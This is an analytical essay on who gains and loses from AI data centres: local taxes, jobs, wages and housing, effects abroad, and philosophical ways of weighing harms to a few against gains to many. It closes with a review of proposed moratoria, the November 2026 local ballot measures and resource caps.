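A data centre can pay a lot of property tax while adding little demand for schools or roads. In parts of Washington State, this revenue lowered residents' taxes and paid for better city services, according to Latham & Watkins' *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026). In Virginia's most developed market, data centres provide almost a third of local government revenue.

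State governments often give part of the money back. Virginia exempts the equipment from sales tax, which cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 financial year, or about $180 per resident. The true loss depends on where companies would have built without the exemption. Virginia's auditor estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere, which would put the loss nearer $160 million. That 90% figure may be too high. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* puts incentives at only about 2% of construction investment at the sites of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which choose locations mainly for power, land and fibre. Even when an exemption does attract a data centre, another state usually loses it.

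Most of the work is temporary. Constructing a typical data center building in Virginia takes a year or more and employs up to 1,500 workers at its peak. The finished building needs about 50 permanent staff. Companies often announce much larger numbers because they use models that add jobs at suppliers and in the shops where workers spend their pay. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that these models apply multipliers to spending and produce gross totals. They do not subtract the jobs that workers such as electricians would have had elsewhere.

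Studies disagree about what happens to local jobs and wages after a data center opens. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* reports that county employment rises by about 3.5% and wages by 5%, but only metropolitan counties gain jobs and businesses. Alvarez and colleagues also find higher employment and wages. Brookings finds only 100 to 200 extra jobs in a typical county and no change in wages.

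The Brookings team compared places that got a data centre with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it. This is a good way to account for companies choosing areas that are already growing, although there were only 52 cancelled projects. An earlier version of the research, reprinted by Site Selection, used a different comparison and found that wages rose by 3 to 4%. That gain disappeared when the team enlarged its sample and revised its results, so any single estimate deserves little weight.

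House prices rise by 2 to 5% in the Brookings results. The owner of a $300,000 home would gain $6,000 to $15,000, and anyone hoping to buy it would have to pay that much more.

### Hiring and pay in jobs exposed to AI

The clearest warning about jobs concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay hardly changed. Part of the fall could be due to software companies hiring too many people in 2021 and to the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022. The economists tried to rule this out by comparing workers within the same firm, but a firm short of money may still cut junior jobs in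 exposed occupations, such as programming, before those in less exposed ones, such as nursing.

Broader studies find much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to their pay records, and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the American economy was not changing unusually fast. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but they did find tentative signs that young people were getting hired into exposed jobs about 14% less often.

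These results are consistent if companies are hiring fewer beginners but dismissing few existing staff. A graduate who never gets a first job is not counted in the figures as having lost one. Experienced workers may even gain. J. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found in 2026 that pay was rising in exposed occupations where experience is highly valued. But people get that experience in junior jobs, which seem to be disappearing.

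Economists disagree about how urgent this is. *We Must Act Now*, a statement from July 2026, calls for immediate action. A good reason to act soon is that training schemes and tax changes take years, while companies can buy AI agents in an afternoon. Economists who would rather wait point out that most measured effects are still small and that governments are bad at predicting which jobs will disappear. Others hope AI itself will help. David Autor of MIT argues that it could let people without elite training do expert work now done by doctors, lawyers and software engineers.

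### How capital's share of income could rise

National income goes partly to workers and partly to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share. Wages can therefore rise while labour's share falls, as long as output per worker grows faster than the share shrinks.

Suppose labour's share of income is 60% and companies install four times as much equipment, with the same number of workers. In a standard model, the result depends on how easily machines can do the work of people, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

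| | Easy to substitute (elasticity 2) | Hard to substitute (elasticity ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +96% | +43% |
| Labour's share | Falls from 60% to 43% | Rises from 60% to 86% |
| Average wage | +40% | +104% |

The average wage rises when more equipment makes each worker more productive, but it can fall when machines take over workers' tasks. If this reduces labour's share of income from 60% to 50%, output per worker has to rise by more than 20% for the average wage to increase (0.6/0.5 = 1.2). Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so" technology for automation that replaces workers but barely raises output. Self-service tills are an example, since the customer does the cashier's work.

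Wages are therefore more likely to rise if AI makes production much cheaper and creates new kinds of work for people, as earlier machines did. It would also help if machines remained unable to do some essential tasks, because people who can do them become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled what happens if machines eventually learn to do those tasks too. In some of their scenarios, wages rise for years as automation advances, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

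Workers who own shares also receive part of the income from capital. But the richest tenth of American households hold close to 90% of the shares that households own, so for most people this income would replace only a little of a lost wage.

### Costs and gains in other countries

Chips and data centres need metals that often come from poorer countries. Chile and Peru earn export income from copper, while people near the mines bear much of the pollution. UN experts estimated that the M23 rebel group in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was collecting about $800,000 a month from the coltan trade around the mines at Rubaya. Coltan contains tantalum, which goes into nearly all electronics. Nobody can trace how much of the harm is due to AI, and phones and cars probably account for more of the demand than AI does.

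People in poorer countries also label training data for AI developers. TIME reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned $1.32 to $2 an hour reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for such content. Their employer, Sama, put the range at $1.46 to $3.74. Some workers said the job had traumatised them. Still, people accepted these wages in a country where steady office work is scarce, and several complained when Sama ended the contract early.

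Disputes over sites abroad are mostly about water. Google planned a data centre in Uruguay that would use 7.6 million litres of water a day, and the plan became public during a severe drought in 2023. The company later switched the design to air cooling. In 2024, a Chilean environmental court partly reversed the permit for a Google project in Santiago, and Google redesigned that project too. Officials in the Malaysian state of Johor rejected nearly 30% of data centre applications in 2024 to protect water and power supplies. Residents and governments can evidently win changes, though switching to air cooling to save water usually increases electricity use.

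Cheap AI services could bring poorer countries larger benefits than any of these projects. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary-school pupils who used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance after school for six weeks did considerably better in tests than those who did not. But when researchers gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser, only those already doing well benefited. Their profits and revenue rose by about 15%, while struggling owners, who had asked the adviser about harder problems, did about 8% worse. Many people can't use these services at all, since 2.2 billion had no internet access in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union.

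AI's demand for memory chips also affects people who live far from any data centre. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) reports IDC's forecast that the average smartphone will cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025. Part of that rise comes from cheap models no longer being sold. For example, if half of all phones sold cost $150 and half cost $600, the average price is $375. If half of the cheap ones are no longer sold, the average rises by 20%, to $450, even though the price of each model stays the same.

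IDC expects companies to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. That would hurt poor buyers, because people who cannot afford a phone cannot use a free chatbot either.

### Gains and losses by group

| Group | Gains | Losses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households on crowded grids, such as PJM | Few from the data centre itself | Higher bills, partly for sites not yet built | Strong on rising costs; data centres' exact share disputed |
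| Households on grids with spare capacity | Possibly lower prices | Risk of paying for equipment nobody needs later | Mixed |
| Neighbours of data centres | Some share in local tax revenue | Noise, and at some sites air pollution or strained water supplies | Strong on emissions; weak on illness at particular sites |
| State and local governments | Property tax | Sales tax exemptions | Strong on the sums; disputed on what companies would have built anyway |
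| Local homeowners and buyers | Owners' homes gain 2–5% | Buyers pay more | Moderate |
| Construction workers | Plenty of temporary work | Few permanent jobs afterwards | Strong |
| Young applicants for exposed jobs | AI tools that may speed up their work | Fewer first jobs | Moderate; the cause is disputed |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Higher pay in some occupations | Possible replacement later | Early and limited |
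| Owners of power plants | Higher prices for the same electricity | Lower prices if demand disappoints | Strong for the gains so far |
| Owners of AI companies and data centres | A larger share of income if automation spreads | Heavy losses if demand disappoints | Mostly theoretical |
| Miners and data workers abroad | Wages | Low pay, pollution and trauma | Well-documented cases; no reliable totals |
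| AI users in poorer countries | Cheap teaching and advice | Bad results for some users | A few good trials |
| Phone buyers worldwide | None from the memory shortage | Higher prices and fewer cheap models | Good for 2026; a forecast for 2027 |

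## How to weigh harms to some against gains to many

People can agree about who gains and who loses from a data centre and still disagree about whether a company should build it, because they may weigh one person's loss against another's gain differently. Economists and philosophers have proposed several conflicting ways to do this.

An invented case shows where they differ. Suppose a data centre makes services cheaper for a million people who live on $90,000 a year, saving each of them $20. It also costs each of 2,000 households near the site $3,000 in higher bills and damaged property. These households live on $30,000 a year. For simplicity, all the gains and losses fall in one year, and each household counts as one person.

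### Adding up money

The gains come to $20 million and the losses to $6 million, so the project adds $14 million. It therefore passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires that the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, but not that they actually do so. Each winner could pay $6 to cover the losses and keep $14.

The test grew out of an argument about Britain's Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846. In 1938 the economist Roy Harrod argued that the public's gain from repeal exceeded the landlords' loss only if one treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Nicholas Kaldor replied a year later that economists did not need to compare people's wellbeing.

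Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened adding up people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with a vast number of thermometers that all work on different principles. He wanted a test that liberals and socialists could both accept, so he looked for changes that would still show a net advantage even if the losers were compensated. But the test in effect counts a dollar the same whether a rich person or a poor one receives it, so calling a project good merely because it passes is a moral judgement.

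The test can also favour whatever already exists. Suppose each neighbour of a data centre would want $5,000 to put up with noisy fans but could afford only $2,000 to get rid of them. Quieter fans would cost the company $3,000 per neighbour. Before construction, noisy fans fail the test because the $3,000 the company would save is less than the $5,000 each neighbour would want. Once the noisy fans are running, replacing them also fails because each neighbour can pay only $2,000 of the $3,000 cost.

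Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends the comparisons that Hicks hoped to avoid. It draws on the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice, which could serve as a common unit. Nobody can measure that unit precisely, but people make rough comparisons all the time, as when they judge that $3,000 matters more to a cleaner than to a surgeon.

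### Adding up wellbeing

Utilitarians choose whatever produces the greatest total benefit, whoever receives it. On the logarithmic curve, each winner gains ln(90,020/90,000), or about 0.000222, and each household loses ln(30,000/27,000), or about 0.105. The gains total 222 and the losses 211, so the project passes narrowly. It would fail if each household lost $3,200 instead of $3,000.

On the −1/c curve, the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of income, and the losses outweigh the gains by about three to one. Two utilitarians can therefore reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about how much extra money helps people who already have plenty.

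Prioritarians add a moral claim, which Parfit (1995) states in *Equality or Priority?*: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He borrows an example from Thomas Nagel in which a parent must choose between moving to a city, where their disabled child could get special treatment, and a suburb, where their healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. A utilitarian would choose the suburb, but a prioritarian may choose the city, because a smaller benefit can matter more if it goes to someone worse off.

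Parfit does not say how much extra weight the worse off should get. In the data centre case, a prioritarian who accepts the logarithmic curve will reject the project if benefits to the poorer households count for just 6% more. If a benefit's weight is inversely proportional to income, the poorer households count about three times as much, and the losses outweigh the gains by three to one. A utilitarian who uses the −1/c curve gets exactly the same result. The two might vote the same way on every project, although the utilitarian thinks extra money does little for the well-off, while the prioritarian thinks it does them a fair amount of good but that this good matters less.

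Prioritarianism also differs from valuing equality for its own sake. Parfit points out that people at high altitude find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a prioritarian cares how badly off the 2,000 households are, not how far they are behind others. If a crash ruined the million winners and did nothing for the households, someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would have to call this an improvement in one respect, but a prioritarian would see no improvement.

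A harder question is whether "worse off" refers to someone's present income or their whole life. Suppose half of the 2,000 households belonged to medical students who would soon earn $300,000. If we consider their whole lives, there is a much weaker case for giving their losses extra weight.

### The worst off, and having enough

John Rawls went further than giving extra weight to the worst off. Under his difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), inequalities of income and wealth are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He thought that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own position in it would protect themselves against ending up at the bottom.

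Rawls meant the principle for a society's main institutions, such as its tax system and property law, so it doesn't directly settle whether one data centre is just. A Rawlsian would ask whether the laws governing data centre construction leave the worst-off group better off than other workable laws would. That group may have much less than $30,000 a year and live nowhere near the site. If easy planning permission produced tax revenue that paid for the worst-off group's health care, the law could be just even though this project hurts 2,000 fairly poor households. The principle also allows AI companies' owners to become enormously rich, provided the poorest would do worse under any alternative.

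Harry Frankfurt thought that philosophers paid too much attention to comparisons between people. In his view, what matters is that people have enough. In a 1987 essay, he imagined ten people who each need five units of medicine to survive, when there are only 40 units. If each person got four units, all ten would die, but five units each for eight people could save those eight. A review of his later book, *On Inequality*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that by "enough" he meant enough to lead a life that it would be reasonable to find satisfying. Frankfurt insisted that his arguments had no political implications.

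His idea can still help us judge the case if we are willing to name a figure. If a household needs $28,000 to have enough, the project fails the test, because it pushes 2,000 households below the line so that people far above it can have $20 more. If $25,000 is enough, no household falls below the line, and we need another principle to decide. Degrowth advocates' version of sufficiency, unlike Frankfurt's, includes a ceiling as well as a floor.

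### Comparing people one at a time

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposed a view called contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of its effects on an individual, and they cannot add their objections together. It is unreasonable to reject a principle that burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

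The data centre fails Scanlon's comparison because no winner can say that missing out on $20 is worse than losing $3,000, and having a million winners doesn't change that. On the logarithmic curve, each household's loss is about 470 times as large as any one winner's gain.

In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in a television station and is receiving very painful shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon expected readers to agree that no number of viewers could justify leaving him there until the match ended. A reader of Bertram (2006), *Philosophers and the World Cup*, replied that Jones suffers a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit. The data centre case has the same feature, so part of the sympathy for the households may come from this difference rather than from any objection to adding up gains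 across people.

Refusing ever to add up gains and losses across people also causes problems. Suppose the incomes were different, and 2,000 households on $300,000 lost $3,000 each so that a million people on $30,000 could gain $20 each. The total gain in log income would be about 33 times the total loss. But each rich household's loss would be about 15 times each poorer person's gain by the same measure, so a strict comparison of individuals would let the rich block the project, which seems wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Parfit's suggestion to give people stronger claims the worse off they are.

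Many philosophers therefore accept some adding up. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, considers someone who can either save one person's life or spare many others a lesser harm. No number of minor headaches seems to outweigh the life, but enough cases of permanent paralysis do seem to. On this view, called partial aggregation, smaller harms count only if they are serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one. A $20 gain would probably not be relevant to a $3,000 loss, but a $1,500 gain might be, and then the million winners would count. Partial aggregation fits most people's judgements, but someone has to decide which harms are relevant. Scanlon admitted that he had not solved the problem.

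### Rights

Robert Nozick objected to any weighing of some people's harms against other people's gains. As Parfit summarises him, most goods already belong to someone, so justice depends on how people acquired them, not on how they end up distributed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick also argued that there are only different people with their own lives, and no larger social being that accepts a loss for its own greater gain in the way a person does by going to the dentist.

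On this view, it matters how the 2,000 households lose their money. The company violates no right if it outbids them for electricity in an open market, but if its turbines send smoke into their homes, it wrongs them in a way that $20 million in gains to other people cannot make up for. Still, Nozick did not want to forbid all pollution, since that would stop nearly everything. He thought a society should allow an activity if the people who gain from it could afford to compensate the people it harms, and he expected victims to be able to claim the money.

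Cowen wants the highest sustainable growth, but he makes an exception for rights too. Econlib's *Stubborn Detachments* quotes his "Principle of Growth Plus Rights", under which inviolable rights "should constrain the quest for higher economic growth". In the same piece, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that this principle should lead Cowen towards open borders and pacifism, which Cowen resists.

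| Rule | Without compensation | If each winner pays $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldor–Hicks test | Passes, $20 million to $6 million | Passes |
| Utilitarian sum, logarithmic curve | Passes narrowly, 222 to 211 | Passes easily, 156 to 0 |
| Utilitarian sum, −1/c curve | Fails by about three to one | Passes |
| Prioritarianism, logarithmic curve | Fails if the households' benefits count about 6% more | Passes |
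| Difference principle | No direct verdict | No direct verdict |
| Comparison of individual complaints | Fails | Passes |
| Sufficiency | Fails if "enough" is between $27,000 and $30,000 | Passes |
| Rights | Depends on how the losses arise | Passes unless the right is one that money cannot buy |

### Why it matters whether anyone pays

With compensation, nearly all these rules approve the project, so people with very different moral views could support it. Even a utilitarian who would have approved the project without compensation has a strong reason to want it paid. On the logarithmic curve, compensation raises the project's net benefit from about 11 to 156, because $6 means little to someone on $90,000 and $3,000 means a lot to someone on $30,000.

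Defenders of the Kaldor–Hicks test answer that economists should judge a project's efficiency and leave voters to decide how to divide the gains. This is sensible if voters take up that question. Otherwise, the households that lose out gain nothing from the fact that they could have been compensated.

Hicks wrote that reforms had usually gone through without compensation, and that progress had left a "roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He advised economists to consider each reform together with some measure of compensation, and to judge the effects of both. He didn't think that losers should always receive compensation, since he regarded that as a question of distribution on which people's interests conflict.

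Hicks also gave a reason for sometimes not compensating people harmed by a change, which is that they might reasonably have allowed for the risk. He thought this was probably decisive for ordinary changes such as new inventions. The argument is fair to an investor in gas plants, who can spread money over many companies, but much less fair to a translator who trained in 2000, because she has only one career and could hardly have foreseen today's AI or insured herself against it. Hicks warned that treating the argument as always decisive would weaken the case for efficiency.

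Compensating the losers has its own costs, since officials have to find them and raise the money. In the invented case, if paying out $6 million wasted another $6 million, each winner would still keep $8. But if a project's expected gain is small, the waste could exceed it. Hicks expected economists to reject many such projects that older methods would have approved.

### When many projects make up for one

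Growth advocates have a good reply to the demand that every project compensate its losers. Someone who loses from one project gains from hundreds of others, so a society that approves every project that passes the Kaldor–Hicks test may eventually leave nearly everyone better off. Hicks made this argument in a 1941 article. Cowen's comparison between Denmark today and Denmark in 1930 uses a similar idea, since many of the changes since then must have hurt somebody.

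Small gains to many people can add up to more than large losses to a few. Suppose a region of a million people approves a series of projects, each of which gives everyone $20 but costs 2,000 people, chosen at random each time, $3,000 each.

| Projects | Average net gain per person | People worse off overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14 | 0.2% |
| 100 | $1,400 | 18% |
| 500 | $7,000 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | $14,000 | 0.5% |

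The share of people who are worse off rises at first, because losses reach more people before the small gains add up. By the five-hundredth project, only people who have borne four or more losses are worse off overall.

This argument depends largely on the losers being chosen at random. If the same 2,000 people bore the cost every time, each would have lost $29,800 after ten projects, while everyone else would have gained $200. In practice, the same people often lose repeatedly. Land near existing polluters is cheap, so a place like Boxtown in Memphis can end up with one polluter after another.

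The gains have to be spread widely too. If each project's $20 million went to a few thousand shareholders, everyone else would face a 1-in-500 chance of losing $3,000, an average loss of $6 per project. The estimates also have to be honest. If companies promised $20 per person and delivered $5, each project would make people $1 poorer on average, and the losses would add up with every further project.

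Above all, people must be able to recover from their losses. Someone who dies because of an early project gets nothing from later ones. A worker who loses her career at 58 may not live to enjoy the growth that follows, even if her grandchildren do. The argument is therefore strong for modest, scattered harms, such as a few extra dollars on electricity bills or a year of construction traffic. It is weak when people become seriously ill, or when the same town gets one polluting plant after another.

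### Deaths and risks of death

Suppose the data centre's turbines also expose 100,000 neighbours to a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, so that on average one of them dies. The usual American figure of $10 million per life implies that people would accept this risk for about $100 each, or $10 million in total. The winners could pay this on top of the $6 million and still keep $4 each.

Economists can fairly say that everyone takes small risks for money or convenience, for instance by driving to the shops. But hardly anyone who would accept $100 for a small risk of death would accept $10 million, or any other sum, for certain death, and nobody can compensate the person who dies.

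Contractualists disagree about when to make the comparison. Some look at people's prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view), when each neighbour faces only a tiny risk. Others look at how things are expected to turn out (the *ex post* view), when somebody will have died, and that person's complaint far outweighs anyone's wish for cheaper services. On the *ex post* view, a society would apparently have to ban driving and air travel as well as gas turbines. Bognar's *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods*, which is about lockdowns, argues against using contractualism for such decisions at all.

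In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) explores compensation as a compromise. He considers Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Jeb is one of ten million people who live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. If an arm is worth $2 million, airlines could pay all ten million people $2 in advance, or pay $2 million to each of the ten or so who lose an arm. Either would cost about $20 million. The *ex ante* view seems to require only the $2 payments, so Jeb would get nothing more after losing his arm. Endörfer calls this callous and argues that a society which permits risky activities owes compensation for the harm people actually suffer.

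Jeb's situation is like that of people who live beside a data centre and never use AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that contractualism's best reply is that Jeb gains from living in a society where others may pursue their own aims, even at some risk to him, because he has the same freedom. This reply is another version of the many-projects argument, with freedom in place of money, and it has the same weakness if Jeb keeps bearing risks and seldom imposes any.

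AI might also save lives, so there could be deaths on both sides. If a data centre led to a drug that saved five people while its turbines killed one, a utilitarian would count lives and approve. A strict comparison of individuals ends in a tie, since each person stands to lose a life. The philosopher John Taurek concluded that he would toss a coin to choose between rescuing one person and rescuing several. Scanlon replied that once one person's claim balances another's, the remaining people should break the tie in favour of the larger group. Zhang objects that a weighted lottery, in which the five have a five-in-six chance of being saved, would also let every person make a difference. Someone who believes in rights will add that the company would kill one person to save the others, which is harder to justify than a choice about whom to rescue.

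Comparing benefits one person at a time also gives odd results when the gains are years of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Parfit's in which everyone will die at 30 unless we act. We can let one woman live to 70, or let her and a million others live to 35. A strict contractualist should help her alone, because 40 extra years is a larger benefit to one person than five. Most people would surely help all of them instead. For the same reason, there would be a strong case for medical AI that gave many patients a few extra years.

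We can identify the people a turbine harms but not the patients a future drug would save. *Ex ante* contractualism tends to favour identifiable people, because one of them may face near-certain harm while each unknown patient faces only a small risk. Rüger calls this implication troubling. Francis argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people instead of certain harm to a few. Francis's argument helps the case for AI research, provided the benefits to patients are likely and not merely possible.

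### People who are not yet born

Large economic policies change who is born, because they affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century, almost everyone alive under faster growth would be a different person from those alive under slower growth. If someone born into a hotter world in 2126 has a life worth living, she therefore cannot complain that a different policy would have made her better off, because she would never have existed under that policy. The same reasoning applies to degrowth, since people in a poorer future could not complain that faster growth would have made them richer.

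This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Utilitarians avoid it by comparing how well off people would be in each future, whoever they are, but they must then decide whether a larger population makes the world better. Parfit thought contractualists should let people object on behalf of everyone's wellbeing, not only their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a theory that allows this is still contractualism. Extinction is even harder for contractualism to address because it would leave no future people to object, though people alive now could object to being killed.

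Rawls had a different worry about growth, which Cowen explains in Cato Unbound. He feared that heavy saving by an early generation would hurt the worst-off group, which in a growing economy is that early generation. Rawls therefore considered John Stuart Mill's idea of an economy that stops growing. A prioritarian has a similar reason to hesitate to sacrifice for people a century from now if they will be seven times as rich. On the logarithmic curve, an extra dollar would do them only a seventh as much good, even before giving the worse off any priority. If climate damage will make them poorer than people today, the prioritarian should sacrifice more for them. Growth can also help poor people alive today, and Rawls's worry does not apply to that growth.

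### Uncertain benefits

The harms from a data centre are often more certain than the gains. Suppose the 2,000 households lose $3,000 for sure, while the million people gain only if the AI turns out well. Every row of the table has the same expected gain in money, $20 million.

| Chance of success | Gain per person if it works | Expected gain in log income | Loss in log income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 | 222 | 211 |
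| 1% | $2,000 | 220 | 211 |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | 201 | 211 |

Measured in money, all three projects look equally good. Measured on the logarithmic curve, the project least likely to succeed is not worthwhile, because each extra thousand in a very large gain is worth less than the one before. Appeals to a small chance of enormous wealth are therefore weaker than they look, at least when the wealth goes to people who are already comfortable. This objection doesn't apply to a small chance of curing a common disease, because the last patient cured gains as much as the first.

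Uncertainty also makes hypothetical compensation less meaningful. If the project in the bottom row fails, as it will 999 times in 1,000, there is no gain to pay anyone from, so the households would need to be paid in advance. If the company valued the gain at $20 million but refused to pay $6 million up front, outsiders would have a reason to doubt its forecast, unless it expected most of the benefit to go to other people.

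### Disagreements about facts and about morals

Each of these rules can support either side of the growth debate. A utilitarian could support degrowth in rich countries if she thought that extra income there adds almost nothing to wellbeing and that production severely damages the climate. A prioritarian could want fast growth if he believed that it helps the poorest people more than redistribution does in the long run. Both might change their minds without changing their moral views, the utilitarian if she learned that the logarithmic curve was right and that clean energy was spreading quickly, and the prioritarian if he learned that the poorest were getting almost none of the gains.

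Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Someone who thinks that no number of $20 gains can justify taking $3,000 from a poor household will not change her mind if the number of winners rises from one million to ten million. A utilitarian who rejected the project using the −1/c curve will change his, because the total welfare gain would then exceed the loss by more than three to one. Asking two opponents whether the larger number would change their minds is a quick way to find out whether they need better evidence or are arguing about what people owe one another.

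## Moratoria, resource caps and conditions on building

People want to limit data centres for different reasons, and no single law would satisfy them all. Governments can halt construction, cap the resources data centres use, charge companies for the damage they do, or help them build faster and share out the gains.

### The Moratorium Act

The best-known American proposal for a halt is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the United States. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that use liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to one rack, about twice what an ordinary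 rack draws. Existing data centres could keep running, but the ban on upgrades might prevent their owners from replacing old chips with faster ones.

The halt would end only when Congress passed laws that expressly lifted it and met a list of conditions. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the gains, and the government would need policies to prevent AI from displacing them. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

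*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's office, states the same aim as Sanders's December 2025 call for a pause: to let democracy catch up with AI. The bill's findings mostly quote technology executives on lost jobs and the dangers of AI, and contain no criticism of economic growth. Its rules about union jobs at new sites make sense only if its sponsors expect building to resume.

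Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Both bills went to committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them. That is unlikely, because most lawmakers in both parties have rejected the idea (Daly, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

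A Congress willing to pass the moratorium could presumably pass the safeguards directly. Supporters can answer that a halt is simpler to write and would give AI companies a strong reason to want the safeguards passed. But the conditions for lifting it are very strict. The climate condition, read literally, excludes any data centre that adds to emissions, and no law can guarantee that AI displaces nobody. A minority of senators could also block the laws needed to end the halt, so a temporary halt might last for decades.

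### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of American communities voted on local restrictions. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 47 and finds that the restrictive side won 46, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for large industrial projects in general.

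Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and five banned them outright, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development that costs over $450 million. In Perry, Ohio, 87% of voters backed a rule that a company seeking a tax break for a very large data centre must first post a bond, which it forfeits if it breaks its promises. Outright bans averaged 78% support. Perry is only one town, but conditions can evidently be as popular as bans.

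Voters' objections were mostly practical. In an October survey that OpenAI paid for, registered voters named higher electricity bills most often (23%), ahead of harm from AI and strain on the grid (15% each) and water use (13%). Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed a local AI data centre in March 2026, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear plant. Answering in their own words, half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centres use. Citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the ballot measures, according to Mahoney (2026) in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, and many wanted a say in what companies build near them.

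Opposition to data centres does not show support for degrowth. Lundry cites a poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Someone who wanted the economy to produce less would oppose them everywhere. Gallup found that 52% of people who said they were not worried about the environment also opposed a local data centre. Jacobin's *Nobody Wants Data Centers in Their Backyard* (2026) attributes the opposition to noise, utility bills and dislike of AI. People who object to higher bills want to keep more of their income, and degrowth would leave many of them with less.

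Degrowth advocates can fairly reply that many opponents do care about water and energy, and that voters were democratically limiting one industry, much as degrowth would. But a voter can want that limit and still want the rest of the economy to grow.

### Whether local bans stop construction

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) counts 603 restrictions that local governments adopted between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. Restrictions were most likely to stop a project when councils adopted them within six months of its announcement. This pattern may overstate the effect of acting early, because some newly announced projects are speculative and would have failed anyway.

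The study also finds that companies can move data centres more easily than most large developments. A local ban may therefore spare a town the noise, but it does little to reduce AI use or national emissions. Those goals require a wider law, and so far no American state has imposed a general halt. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on sites of 20 megawatts or more, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*.

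### Caps, environmental taxes and grid-cost rules

A cap limits the total power or compute that data centres may use. Singapore caps new building. After lifting a three-year moratorium in 2022, it set the cap at 60 megawatts a year, according to MetProperty's *Johor Emerges as Data Centre Hotspot as Singapore Hits Capacity Wall*. The government chooses which projects to accept. A government could also auction permits.

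A cap on power suits people mainly concerned about the environment. It is much less useful to people who fear advanced AI, because compute could keep growing as chips became more efficient. A cap on total compute would limit that growth, but it would restrict hospitals and weather forecasters as well as the few companies that train the most powerful models. People who want AI slowed therefore mostly prefer limits on training.

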